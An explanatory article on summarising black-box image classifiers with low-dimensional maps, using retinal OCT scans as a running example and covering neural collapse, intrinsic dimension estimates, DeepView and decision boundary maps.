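# Low-dimensional manifolds that summarise a black-box classifier's decisions and class structure

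## What is a low-dimensional summary of a classifier?

A low-dimensional summary of a classifier is a map that gives every input a position in a space of a few dimensions, where the position alone determines the class the classifier assigns. Researchers build these maps because a modern image classifier processes tens of thousands of pixel values using millions of parameters, and nobody can work out its reasons by inspecting the pixels or the parameters. On a good map, the classes occupy separate regions, subtypes of a class lie in different parts of its region, and a path between regions corresponds to a gradual, visible change in the input.

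A classifier is a function that assigns each input a label from a fixed list. Engineers fit it to examples whose labels they know. For a new input, it usually computes a probability for each class, with the probabilities adding up to one, and outputs the most probable class as the label. A neural network first computes layers of intermediate numbers, called features. In *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) write this pipeline as ŷ = g(f(x)), where an extractor f turns the image x into features z = f(x) and a classifier head g turns z into the prediction ŷ. In ResNet50, a widely used image network, z is a list of 2,048 numbers. A classifier is a black box when people can observe its predictions but cannot tell from its parameters why it made them, and listing all 2,048 features does not help much.

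### Retinal scans as a running example

A public collection of eye scans makes a convenient example. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate Explanation Model for Image Classifiers using Class Association Embedding*, used it to test the most developed of the map-building methods, and it is a common benchmark for retinal classifiers generally. The scans come from optical coherence tomography (OCT), which measures how light reflects from successive depths of the eye. As Ly, Phu and colleagues (2018) explain in *An evidence‐based approach to the routine use of optical coherence tomography*, the scanner sets many such depth profiles side by side to form a cross-section that resembles a microscope slide of the retina. Kermany (2018), in *Large Dataset of Labeled Optical Coherence Tomography (OCT) and Chest X-Ray Images*, published the images in four folders, one per class:

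- **Normal:** the layers of the retina run across the image as smooth, unbroken bands.
- **Drusen:** small deposits push the lowest layer of the retina up into rounded mounds.
- **Choroidal neovascularisation (CNV):** new blood vessels grow up through the membrane beneath the retina, and the scan shows bright material there, often with dark pockets of fluid.
- **Diabetic macular edema (DME):** fluid from leaking vessels collects inside the retina and appears as dark, rounded spaces.

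These labels are coarser than the diseases they describe. *OCTDL* (2023), which describes another set of retinal scans, shows a single hard deposit at an early stage of macular degeneration, then a saw-tooth row of medium-sized deposits, then a broad detachment with fluid under the retina. The label "drusen" covers much of that range. The boundary between drusen and CNV is also unclear. Ly and colleagues report that 11 per cent of eyes with intermediate macular degeneration have small pockets of fluid between neighbouring drusen, and they advise clinicians to treat this as a subclinical form of CNV. A map might show this kind of structure, which is lost in a list of four labels.

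Version 3 of the dataset, the current one, has 108,312 training scans from 4,686 patients. *Recent Advanced Deep Learning Architectures for Retinal Fluid Segmentation* lists 51,140 normal scans, 37,206 CNV, 11,349 DME and 8,617 drusen. Students removed the unusable images, four ophthalmologists independently graded the rest, and two senior retinal specialists verified the labels. The test set has a further 1,000 scans, 250 per class. Xie and colleagues trained on 8,000 scans per class, which included nearly all the drusen scans, and tested on 250 per class.

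The version of the dataset matters because one patient contributes many scans, and adjacent slices of one eye look almost identical. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, found that 92 per cent of the test images in version 2 came from patients who also appeared in the training set, compared with none in version 3. A small network scored 91 per cent on version 2 as supplied, but 67 per cent when they split the same data by patient. The collection also contains duplicates. *OCT-SelfNet* removed identical images from its copy, which reduced it from 109,559 scans to 101,565. Leakage affects a map as much as a classifier. If the test scans are near-copies of training scans, they will land in the right region whether or not the map has captured anything general.

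### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for the label of a single input. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, gave an early and very general version for two classes. If p(x) is the probability of the positive class, the explanation at an input x₀ is the gradient ∇p(x₀), which has one entry for each number in the input. A large positive entry means that a small increase in that number would raise the probability sharply, and a negative entry means that it would lower the probability. Colouring each pixel of an image by its entry produces a heat map. Another way to make a heat map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how much the prediction changes. Dataset Ninja's *ZhangLabData* reports that the retinal dataset's creators ran this occlusion test on 491 scans and found that the patches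 that most affected the prediction were mostly areas of recognisable disease.

Heat maps can mislead even about the single image they explain. Xie and colleagues show a scan with a lesion on which LIME, a popular method that perturbs regions of an image and fits a simple model to the results, also highlighted a patch outside the retinal tissue. Covering that patch lowered the classifier's probability slightly, but only covering the lesion changed the label. Even a correct heat map shows only which regions mattered, not what about them mattered or whether the same thing matters in other eyes.

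A global explanation covers the decision rule across the whole range of inputs. Koriche (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, defines one such explanation as a small set K of input variables. The score of K is the probability that the classifier gives the same label to a random input and to a second random input that agrees with it on K. This is sensible for a table of patient data but suits images poorly, since a druse can appear at any pixel and no fixed set of pixels will include it in every eye. Other global methods replace the classifier with a rule list or a small decision tree, but Xie and colleagues object that these are too coarse to account for individual cases. Baehrens and colleagues also noticed that averaging over inputs hides local differences. In their toy problem, both variables are equally important overall, yet along some stretches of the boundary only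 one of them has any effect.

A map is a different kind of global explanation. It constructs a few new variables instead of selecting from the existing input variables, and it still gives each input its own position.

### Manifolds, codes and projections

A photograph can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, perhaps 65,536 of them. Photographs of a lamp taken as it turns through a full circle on a turntable trace out a closed loop in that space. The loop is a one-dimensional manifold, where a manifold is a smooth, possibly curved surface of few dimensions inside a space with many more. One number, the lamp's angle, determines where a photograph lies on the loop, and this number is the photograph's code.

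An autoencoder has an encoder E, which compresses an input to a code of d numbers, and a decoder G, which turns the code back into an input. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average reconstruction error ‖G(E(x)) − x‖. Because this error adds up over all pixels, a short code tends to capture features that alter the entire image, such as overall brightness and the tilt of the retina, before it captures a small mound that alters a few hundred pixels. A plain autoencoder therefore does not yet explain any classifier. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network learns to generate images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones, while the discriminator learns to tell them apart. Training the two against each other makes the generated images more realistic, whereas a plain autoencoder often produces blurry ones. Class association embedding, the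 method of Xie and colleagues, combines an encoder and decoder with a discriminator and reserves a separate code of eight numbers for class-related information. SIAT's *Efficient Algorithm Enables Translation of Black-box AI Models* (2026), a notice from the Shenzhen institute where they work, announces the method's successor, class-association manifold learning.

Eight dimensions are too many to plot directly, so researchers project the summary down to two or three dimensions for viewing. They mostly use three techniques.

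Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. Each axis is a weighted sum of the original numbers, so PCA is easy to interpret and to apply to new inputs. However, it can't unroll a curved surface and can only flatten it.

t-SNE starts from neighbourhoods. It converts distances in the original space into probabilities pᵢⱼ that points i and j are neighbours, does the same for positions on the page to get qᵢⱼ, and moves the points around to reduce the sum of pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ/qᵢⱼ). That sum penalises tearing true neighbours apart much more than it penalises putting strangers together. Close neighbours in a t-SNE plot therefore deserve some trust, while the size of a cluster and the width of the gap between two clusters deserve very little.

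UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays out the network by pulling linked points together and pushing unlinked points apart. It usually runs faster than t-SNE on large collections and can place new inputs on an existing plot. As with t-SNE, long distances on the plot need careful interpretation. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) uses UMAP to give a global view of a classifier, plotting all observations in two dimensions and using marker shape to show the predicted class.

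The standard forms of these techniques do not use class labels, so if the classes separate on the plot, the separation was already present in the data the technique was applied to.

### The task, stated formally

Let b be the classifier. Its inputs x consist of D numbers each (65,536 for a greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels) and its labels run from 1 to C. The task is to find a map m that turns each x into a code m(x) of d numbers, with d far smaller than D, and a readout r, a simple rule that turns a code into a label, so that the two together reproduce b's decisions. A natural score is the agreement

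A(m, r) = P( r(m(x)) = b(x) ),

the probability, over inputs drawn from the population of interest, that readout and classifier give the same label. The comparison is with b(x) and not with the correct diagnosis. When the classifier mistakes a drusen scan for a normal one, a good summary puts that scan among the normals as well. Some methods add a decoder from codes back to inputs, which lets a person pick a point on the map and look at the scan that belongs there. The decoder is useful but the definition does not require it.

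The readout must be simple because one of unlimited complexity could redo the classifier's work. If m leaves the image unchanged and r is b itself, agreement is perfect but nothing is explained. *Metric Learning in Histopathological Image Classification* uses a very simple readout. It labels a tissue image by a vote among the nearest training images in a learned space, so a pathologist can look at the images behind a prediction. Xie and colleagues test their codes with a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, which is much harder to follow.

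The class probabilities are also a code with high agreement, but they can lose most of the variation within a class. With four classes, the probabilities add up to one, so three numbers are enough to specify them. The readout picks the largest probability, and A equals exactly 1. But two CNV scans that both get a 99 per cent probability of CNV will land on practically the same spot, however different the eyes are.

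### What a good map has to do

Besides agreeing with the classifier's decisions, a map should arrange inputs by class and by subtype within a class, and a person should be able to read it. A map can meet some of these requirements without meeting others, as an invented example shows. Suppose a classifier receives three measurements of a scan and labels it "diseased" whenever mound height plus fluid area exceeds 3.

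| Scan | Mound height | Fluid area | Brightness | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 20 | normal |
| B | 0 | 0 | 70 | normal |
| C | 5 | 0 | 25 | diseased |
| D | 8 | 0 | 90 | diseased |
| E | 0 | 6 | 40 | diseased |
| F | 1 | 6 | 80 | diseased |

Adding mound height to fluid area gives a one-number map that anyone can read, and a threshold at 3 reproduces every label. But the diseased scans fall at 5, 6, 7 and 8, with the two fluid cases between the two mound cases, so the map doesn't separate the two diseases. If PCA is applied to all three measurements instead, the first component is almost pure brightness, because brightness varies far more than the other two. Normal scan B then lands between diseased scans E and F, so no threshold recovers the labels. A plot of mound height against fluid area reproduces the labels, separates the diseases and is easy to read, with the normal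 scans in the corner, the mound cases along one axis and the fluid cases along the other. If each point on that plot is replaced with fifty different weighted sums of its two coordinates, a linear rule still gives every label and the groups stay apart, but the map is unreadable.

Baehrens and colleagues encountered the lost-subtype problem in real data. They trained a classifier to separate the flower *Iris versicolor* from two other species, *setosa* and *virginica*, which shared a single label. Their local explanations showed that *setosa* differs from *versicolor* by having smaller petals and *virginica* by having larger ones. A map that ordered flowers by how unlike *versicolor* they are would put both species at the same end, whereas ordering them by petal area puts the two at opposite ends with *versicolor* in the middle.

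### Two kinds of access to the classifier

Some methods directly project the classifier's features z = f(x), or its output probabilities, collected over many inputs. The features contain everything the head g needs to produce the label, but it is an open question how much of that information the projection loses. Collecting features also requires the model's files. *UNBOX* (2026) points out that several methods for describing a vision model as a whole need gradients or internal activations, so they cannot work when a user receives only output probabilities.

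Other methods train a separate encoder on inputs and labels, without using the classifier's internals. Class association embedding needs only these pairs, so it can be applied to a classifier of any design, and its decoder can turn points on the map back into images. However, the map comes from a second, separately trained network, which may rely on different evidence from the classifier's. If the labels come from the dataset instead of from b, the map may describe the data more than the classifier.

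## Why might a few dimensions be enough?

Three numbers specify the class probabilities for the four retinal classes, and in general C − 1 numbers are enough for C classes. A two-class task therefore needs only one number, with no loss of accuracy.

The features can also be reduced to a few numbers. Most image classifiers end in a linear head, which gives each class a score s_c = w_c · z + b_c, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the class with the highest score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which is highest, so the decision depends only on the differences between scores. For the four retinal classes, the differences s₁ − s₄, s₂ − s₄ and s₃ − s₄ are enough, and each is also a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Anyone with access to the head's weights can therefore write down, without any training, a linear map from ResNet50's 2,048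 features to three numbers that determine the classifier's decision on every input.

Separating C classes does not strictly require even C − 1 dimensions. Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán (2014), in *The role of dimensionality reduction in linear classification*, point out that two dimensions can hold any number of classes if each class sits at its own corner of a regular polygon, because a straight line can then separate any corner from the rest. The gaps between classes narrow as the number of classes grows. In C − 1 dimensions, all the classes can be equally far apart, and adding more dimensions cannot widen the gaps. Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán tested this by training a flexible map and a linear classifier together. On two to six interleaved spirals of 500 points each, C − 1 dimensions typically brought the error to zero. On a harder task, separating posts from two computer-hardware newsgroups,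 a single learned dimension gave an error of 13.1 per cent, against 42.1 per cent for two principal components, which ignore the labels.

Preserving accuracy with the eight-dimensional class-related codes of class association embedding is therefore a weak achievement by itself. A learned manifold has to add something that three numbers lack, either structure within the classes or a decoder that maps back to the input. Learned maps may not keep the structure within classes. In the spirals experiment, each class shrank almost to a point, and Wang and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that the ideal map for a linear classifier removes all variation unrelated to the label, including the shape of each class.

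### Neural collapse

Ordinary training pushes deep networks towards the same arrangement, even though they aren't designed to reach it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named this neural collapse in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven image datasets, continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly, and tracked the last-layer features throughout.

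One part of it is that images of the same class draw together. Let μ_c be the average feature vector of class c and μ_G the average over all classes. The matrix Σ_W describes how images scatter around their own class mean, and Σ_B describes how the class means scatter around μ_G. The usual measure of collapse is

NC1 = Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C,

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † denotes an inverse taken only along the directions in which the class means differ. It is roughly the spread within classes divided by the spread between them, and it falls towards zero as training continues.

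Meanwhile the class means spread out evenly around μ_G. The vectors from μ_G to the means approach equal lengths, and the angle between any two of them approaches the same value θ. In the limit, these C vectors sum to zero when scaled to length one, so the squared length of their sum, C + C(C − 1) cos θ, is also zero, which gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1). The means then form a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. The head's weight vectors also line up with the centred means, so the classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

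With three classes, the corners can sit at (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). They form an equilateral triangle with sides of length √3, or about 1.73, and the angle between any two corner vectors is 120 degrees, with cosine −½. Suppose images scatter around their corner with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction of the plane. Then Σ_W is 0.01 times the identity matrix, Σ_B is 0.5 times the identity, and NC1 is (0.02 + 0.02)/3, or about 0.013. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 lowers NC1 a hundredfold. Scatter at right angles to the plane does not affect NC1, because the class means do not differ in those directions. A network can therefore have a very small NC1 and still keep differences between subtypes outside the plane.

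For the retinal classes, full collapse would put drusen exactly as far from CNV as from normal scans. The class means would no longer reflect the clinical closeness of drusen and early CNV, and the subtypes inside each class would disappear. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) observed this kind of loss in *Hypernym Bias*, using ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of photographs. Their networks learned to separate broad groups of categories early in training and specific categories later. As the features collapsed, they gradually lost the relations between categories. A copy of a network saved before the end of training may therefore give a more informative map than the finished network.

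Real classifiers often fall well short of full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the 2020 measurements the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about 10⁻⁴ for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues also trained without data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images that most practitioners now use. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) extends the theory to transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches that exchange information. But training need not reach the theoretical optimum, and *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports that collapse may not occur during standard training.

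Collapse on the training images also may not carry over to new ones. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet-18 network collapsed on its training photographs but not on test photographs. This is encouraging for mapping new patients, because their scans are likely to keep more variation than the training scans. But some of that variation will reflect the classifier's uncertainty rather than subtypes.

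### How many dimensions do features occupy?

The argument from the output gives the number of dimensions the decision needs. Other research estimates how many dimensions the features use, which is called their intrinsic dimension. The photographs of the turning lamp have an intrinsic dimension of one, however many pixels they contain.

*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimated intrinsic dimension with a method called TwoNN. For each point, TwoNN computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional manifold at that small scale, the fraction of points whose ratio exceeds μ is μ⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away as the first for half the points on a line, a quarter on a plane, and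 about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Given N points, the best-fitting dimension is N divided by the sum of log μᵢ, where μᵢ is the ratio for point i.

They applied this to fourteen networks trained on ImageNet. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimate for images of one category rose to between 100 and 120 in the first half of the network and then fell steadily. In the last hidden layer, which holds 512 to 4,096 numbers depending on the network, a sample of about 2,000 images from all categories gave estimates from 12 to 25, well below the output-vector baseline of 999 dimensions for 1,000 categories. The sample had only about two images per category, so these estimates describe how the categories are arranged at least as much as the variation within them. The surface also appears to be strongly curved, since in one VGG network TwoNN gave about 18 dimensions, while PCA needed about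 200 components to cover 90 per cent of the variance.

A low estimate does not guarantee that anyone can compress the features to that many dimensions without loss. In *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018) estimated that a ResNet's 512 features had an intrinsic dimension of 19, and trained a second network to compress them to that size. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories fell from 83.4 to 77.0 per cent.

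Recent measurements on transformers give similar results. *Twins* (2026) estimates that the 768 features of SigLIP, an image encoder trained on captioned pictures, have about 15 dimensions. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) used 80,000 ImageNet images to measure individual attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between image patches. The estimated dimension rose through the first half of the network and fell in the last few layers, whether or not the network was trained on labels. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) found the same rise and fall across 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that this pattern appears early in the training of language models and persists.

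The pattern is robust, but it probably doesn't reflect the true dimension. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in a network whose layers stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, as nearly all standard layers do. Such a layer can bend or flatten a sheet but cannot turn it into a solid block, so the rising half of the curve must measure something else. In the early layers of the language models they examined, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved the ratios between them towards one and raised the estimate. The estimate closely followed how evenly the variance was spread over directions, and they found the same connection in image networks.

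In a table of 18 vision models in *SeeSE3* (2026), TwoNN estimates 10.8 dimensions for DINOv3, a current image encoder, but only 5.0 for the raw pixels. If both figures were right, the features would have more dimensions than the pixels that determine them. The result also depends on the estimator. For Meta's Perception Encoder, TwoNN gives 14.9 dimensions, while a related estimator gives 6.9.

Irrelevant variation can make the estimated dimension too low. Ansuini and colleagues added a random overall brightness to each image of a handwritten digit, and the estimate for the pixels fell from about 13 to about 3. Varying the brightness stretches the cloud of images so far in one direction that each image's neighbours lie almost along a line. A network that removes brightness in its early layers will then appear to gain dimensions. Retinal scans also differ in overall brightness, so a low estimate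 for their pixels would be weak evidence that the disease is simple.

These estimates are a poor guide to whether a map should have eight dimensions or fifteen, especially because TwoNN tends to underestimate values above about 20. The argument from the output is a stronger reason to expect that a few dimensions can reproduce the decision, but it doesn't show that they will also capture subtypes.

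### Which layer should a map use?

The last layer separates the classes most cleanly, but it may do so by discarding subtypes that a reader wants to see. Earlier layers keep more of these subtypes, mixed with brightness, tilt, scanner noise and other details irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Researchers can examine this trade-off by freezing a network and training a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict new labels from the features at one location. If the probe succeeds, those features contain the new distinction in an easily readable form. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues ran more than 144,000 such tests on vision and language transformers in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026). For a vision transformer trained with labels, probes on the final output averaged 66.0 per cent over 18 image datasets, and probes at the best location for each dataset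 averaged 4.4 points more. That gain is an upper bound, because they picked the best location by its test score.

Across the vision models, the best location was most often in the final block of layers, at an intermediate step rather than at the block's output. Always using that step recovered 2.3 of the 4.4 points. Middle layers did clearly better on Quickdraw, a collection of doodles, and gains were generally larger for datasets on which the probes made more errors. It therefore seems sensible to try the features just before the output first, and to go further back when the structure of interest differs greatly from what the network learned to classify. Because a probe needs labels for the new distinction, it can help choose a layer for showing known subtypes but not for finding unknown ones.

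### How much subclass information survives?

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested directly whether collapse destroys subtypes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs, for example aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until its last-layer features had, by the standard measures, collapsed into five clusters.

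Within each cluster, the two original classes were still separate. Yang and colleagues projected each cluster to two dimensions with t-SNE, split it into two groups with an automatic clustering method, and trained a linear classifier on the features with these groups as labels. This classifier identified the original ten classes in new photographs with 93 per cent accuracy, nearly matching a network trained on all ten labels. The separation remained after 1,000 passes through the training data. The researchers had to know that each merged class contained two subclasses, which someone exploring an unfamiliar disease would not know.

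More recent work also suggests that a low NC1 can coexist with considerable within-class structure. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) trained networks with six hidden layers on four small image collections. NC1 fell by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but within-class variability rose when measured by the shape of the point cloud. For networks that learn without labels, *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) requires collapse only along the directions that matter to a decision, so subtypes can remain separate along other directions.

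Whether subclasses remain distinct in the last layer depends on the network and on how different they look. Yang and colleagues saw the hidden subclasses in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG. When they trained on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100, each made up of five related classes, the classes within a group separated only partially. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles but stayed apart from buses and trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. The classes separated much better when they were grouped at random. Grades of drusen look similar to each other, much as crabs and lobsters do, so a retinal classifier's last layer may well blur them together.

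## How can a classifier's own features be projected onto a map?

The usual way to map a trained classifier is to run a set of inputs through it, record the features in its last hidden layer, project them to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, and colour each point by its class. The classifier needs no further training.

*Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a classifier of telescope images. Astronomers look for exploding stars by subtracting an older image of the sky from a new one. Most of the spots that remain are subtraction errors, called "bogus", and the classifier has to separate these from real events. It reduces each candidate's 1,800 pixel values to 64 features before making its final decision. The researchers projected these features with UMAP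 and coloured each point by whether the classifier was right and, if not, what kind of mistake it made. Real and bogus candidates formed two broad areas, and most of the misclassified candidates lay where the areas met.

Within the bogus area, mostly dark candidates also grouped together, separately from candidates with a bright spot next to a dark one, which result from slight misalignment of the two images. All of these had the same label in training, so the map showed structure within the class that the labels did not provide. This evidence is informal because the researchers hand-picked the example images in their figure, placed them only approximately, and chose UMAP's settings from 20 combinations by how widely the points spread out. They recommend using the map alongside quantitative tests.

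A plot like this is also blank between the points. If a retinal map has a gap between the normal scans and the drusen scans, the reader can't see where the label changes, or whether part of the gap is labelled DME. Filling the gap requires an input for every empty position, which the classifier can then label.

### DeepView

*DeepView* (Schulz, Hinder and Hammer, 2019) fills in the background this way. It also arranges the points differently, using a distance that takes the classifier's output into account. It needs only class probabilities from the classifier, not its features.

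The distance starts from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. If p and q are the lists and m is their average, then

D(p, q) = ½ Σ p_c log(p_c/m_c) + ½ Σ q_c log(q_c/m_c),

where the sums run over the classes c. For p = (0.9, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.9), m is (0.5, 0.5). Both sums equal 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, so D is about 0.37 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. DeepView uses the square root, about 0.61. Two inputs with equal outputs get 0.

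Comparing only the two ends would miss what happens in between. Two normal scans might both get (0.9, 0.1) while the images halfway between them get (0.1, 0.9). DeepView therefore places evenly spaced points u₀, u₁, …, uₙ on the straight line from input x to input y and adds up the changes along the way. With h(u) for the class probabilities at u, the distance is

d(x, y) = Σ [ (1 − λ) √D(h(uᵢ₋₁), h(uᵢ)) + λ ‖uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁‖ ],

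where the sum runs over the n steps and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the share of ordinary distance.

Suppose two scans are an ordinary distance of 1 apart and λ is 0.65, the value Schulz and colleagues used. If the output stays constant along the line, d is 0.65. If it changes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) in a single step, d is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.61, or about 0.86. Using more steps raises the 0.61 slightly, up to a limit of 0.66 when the probability moves steadily in one direction. For the two normal scans with a diseased stretch between them, the output changes and changes back, so d is at least 1.07, which is more than for a normal scan and a diseased one at the same ordinary distance.

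At λ = 0, all inputs in a region of constant output would collapse to a single point, and at λ = 1, the classifier would have no influence. Schulz and colleagues tried values from 0.2 to 0.8 and kept the largest one that still grouped inputs by predicted class. The right value also depends on the pixel scale, since doubling every pixel value doubles the ordinary distance but leaves the classifier's part unchanged.

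UMAP then arranges the inputs on the page according to these distances. To colour the background, DeepView lays a fine grid over the page and constructs an input for each grid position r:

x(r) = Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ) θᵢ / Σ (wᵢ/σᵢ).

This is a weighted average of images θᵢ, one for each data point. The weight wᵢ = 1/(1 + a‖r − yᵢ‖²ᵇ) is largest for points yᵢ close to r on the page, and the constants a and b control how quickly the weights fall off. σᵢ adjusts for how crowded the data are around point i. DeepView fits the θᵢ so that the data points map back to themselves as closely as possible. It then runs the classifier on every constructed image and colours the corresponding spot by the predicted class, with stronger colour for more certain predictions.

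### Tests of DeepView

Schulz and colleagues tested DeepView on a ResNet-20 network that classified 91.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and mapped 300 of those photographs. To check the arrangement of the points, they labelled each one by a vote among its five nearest neighbours on the map. The vote matched the classifier's label 96.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.3 per cent for UMAP with ordinary distances between images. This match rate is the agreement score A, with the neighbour vote as a very simple readout. However, the comparison favours DeepView because its distances already include the classifier's output. UMAP applied to the last-layer features would have been a much stronger baseline.

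They also checked the background by mapping each photograph to its position on the page and then reconstructing an image from that position. The classifier gave the reconstruction the same label as the original for 99.5 per cent of the photographs used to fit the inverse map, but for only 83.3 per cent of the others, so the background colour was wrong at about one in six of the positions in this second group. For Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, the figures were 98.6 and 95.0 per cent.

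The map did show some behaviour that an accuracy score would not. Schulz and colleagues added a photograph of a ship, altered slightly so that the network labelled it a car. It appeared in a small pocket of "car" inside the "ship" area, and the images constructed along a path through the pocket all looked like ships. In another test, they planted a backdoor in a clothing classifier by adding a small pattern to some training images of one class and labelling them as another. The network still scored 90 per cent on clean test images. On a map of 600 images, 20 of them tampered with, some of the "trousers" points lay oddly close to the bags. Images constructed at that spot showed bags with a mark in the top right corner. Someone who didn't know about the backdoor, as the researchers did, could plausibly have found it the same way.

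Computing the distances took about 90 seconds on a desktop computer. The time grows with the square of the number of inputs, so mapping the full retinal training set would require a faster method.

### Decision boundary maps

DeepView belongs to a family of methods that colour the whole map by predicted class. All of them need an inverse projection, a rule that turns a position on the map into an input, and they differ mainly in how they get one. Decision boundary maps (DBM) usually project the data with UMAP or t-SNE, then train a separate network to predict each input from its position. The supervised version (SDBM) trains an autoencoder with an added penalty for misclassification, and uses the encoder as the projection and the decoder as its inverse. *ShapDBM* (2026) builds the map in a space of Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from the individual input variables.

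*Quantitative and Qualitative Comparison of Decision-Map Techniques for Explaining Classification Models* (Wang, Machado and Telea, 2023) compared DBM, SDBM and DeepView using four kinds of classifier on four datasets. DBM did best on handwritten digits, SDBM on pictures of clothes, and DeepView on news reports described by 5,000 word scores, where DBM failed. The DBM maps also had islands of one class where there were no data points, and it was impossible to tell from the maps alone whether the classifier really had such regions.

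One test of the maps turns a position into an input, projects that input back onto the map, and repeats this up to ten times. On a reliable part of the map, the label should stay the same. On the DBM maps, it often changed after the first round, and most of the unstable areas contained no data. SDBM had the smoothest boundaries but did worst on this test.

All inverse projections have a more basic limitation. They turn two numbers into an input, so all the inputs they can produce lie on a two-dimensional surface, however many dimensions the data have. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, confirmed this by estimating intrinsic dimension, and *LCIP* (2026) describes existing inverse projections in the same way. The map therefore shows the decision boundary only where it crosses that surface.

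Wang and Telea later compared six inverse projections in *Investigating Desirable Properties of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*. They projected and reconstructed 5,000 images of handwritten digits, then measured the average squared error. They also estimated how many dimensions the reconstructed images occupied by counting the directions that held at least 1 per cent of the variance around each image. The original images occupied about 20 dimensions.

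| Method | Source of the inverse projection | Reconstruction error | Dimensions after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBM | separately trained network | 0.037 | 4.7 |
| SDBM | decoder of an autoencoder | 0.053 | 2.5 |
| DeepView | weighted averages of images | 0.029 | 7.6 |

DeepView reconstructs the data best, but it does so by crumpling the sheet to pass close to more of the points. Away from the data, its estimated dimension also falls to about 2. Wang and Telea showed that crumpling can distort decision boundaries, using iris flowers described by only three measurements so that the whole space could be viewed directly. Logistic regression has a flat boundary, but DeepView drew it as jagged and broken because the crumpled sheet crossed it many times. They therefore advise against DeepView and prefer smoother methods such as DBM and SDBM. The opposite error also occurred in the same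 experiment, when a decision tree assigned one class to two separate regions and none of the six methods showed them as separate.

An island on a decision map is therefore weak evidence of an island in the classifier, because it might connect to the rest of its class through directions that the sheet leaves out. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) supports this possibility for image classifiers. It links four images of one class into a loop of paths along which the label stays the same, then tries to fill the loop with a surface of images that share the label. The results suggest that decision regions are in one piece and have no holes, although the method checks the labels only at a finite set of points and allows images that no camera would produce. The pocket of "car" in the DeepView map could well be part of the main "car" region.

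The same result raises a doubt about DeepView's distances. The formal definition uses the shortest of all possible paths between two inputs, but DeepView uses the straight line to save time. The midpoint of the line between two retinal scans is an image of one eye overlaid on another, which the classifier may well mislabel. If there is also a curved path along which the label stays constant, the straight line overstates how far apart the classifier places the two scans.

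### Graphs of predictions

In *Topological structure of complex predictions*, Liu, Dey and Gleich (2022) summarise a classifier by grouping real inputs that are similar and have similar predictions, then drawing the groups as a network of linked dots. The method does not use an inverse projection.

For image classifiers, the method first links each input to its five nearest neighbours, using last-layer features reduced to 128 dimensions by PCA. It smooths the class probabilities by averaging them over linked inputs and rescales each class to run from 0 to 1. Then it repeatedly splits the data into smaller groups. In each group, it finds the class whose probability varies most and divides that probability's range into two slightly overlapping halves. It then separates each half into pieces whose inputs are connected by neighbour links. Splitting stops when a piece is small enough (at most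 25 images in the photograph experiments) or when its probabilities hardly vary. The method merges tiny pieces into their neighbours, links any two pieces that share an input, and adds a few more links to keep small clusters from being isolated. Each piece appears as a pie chart of its predicted classes.

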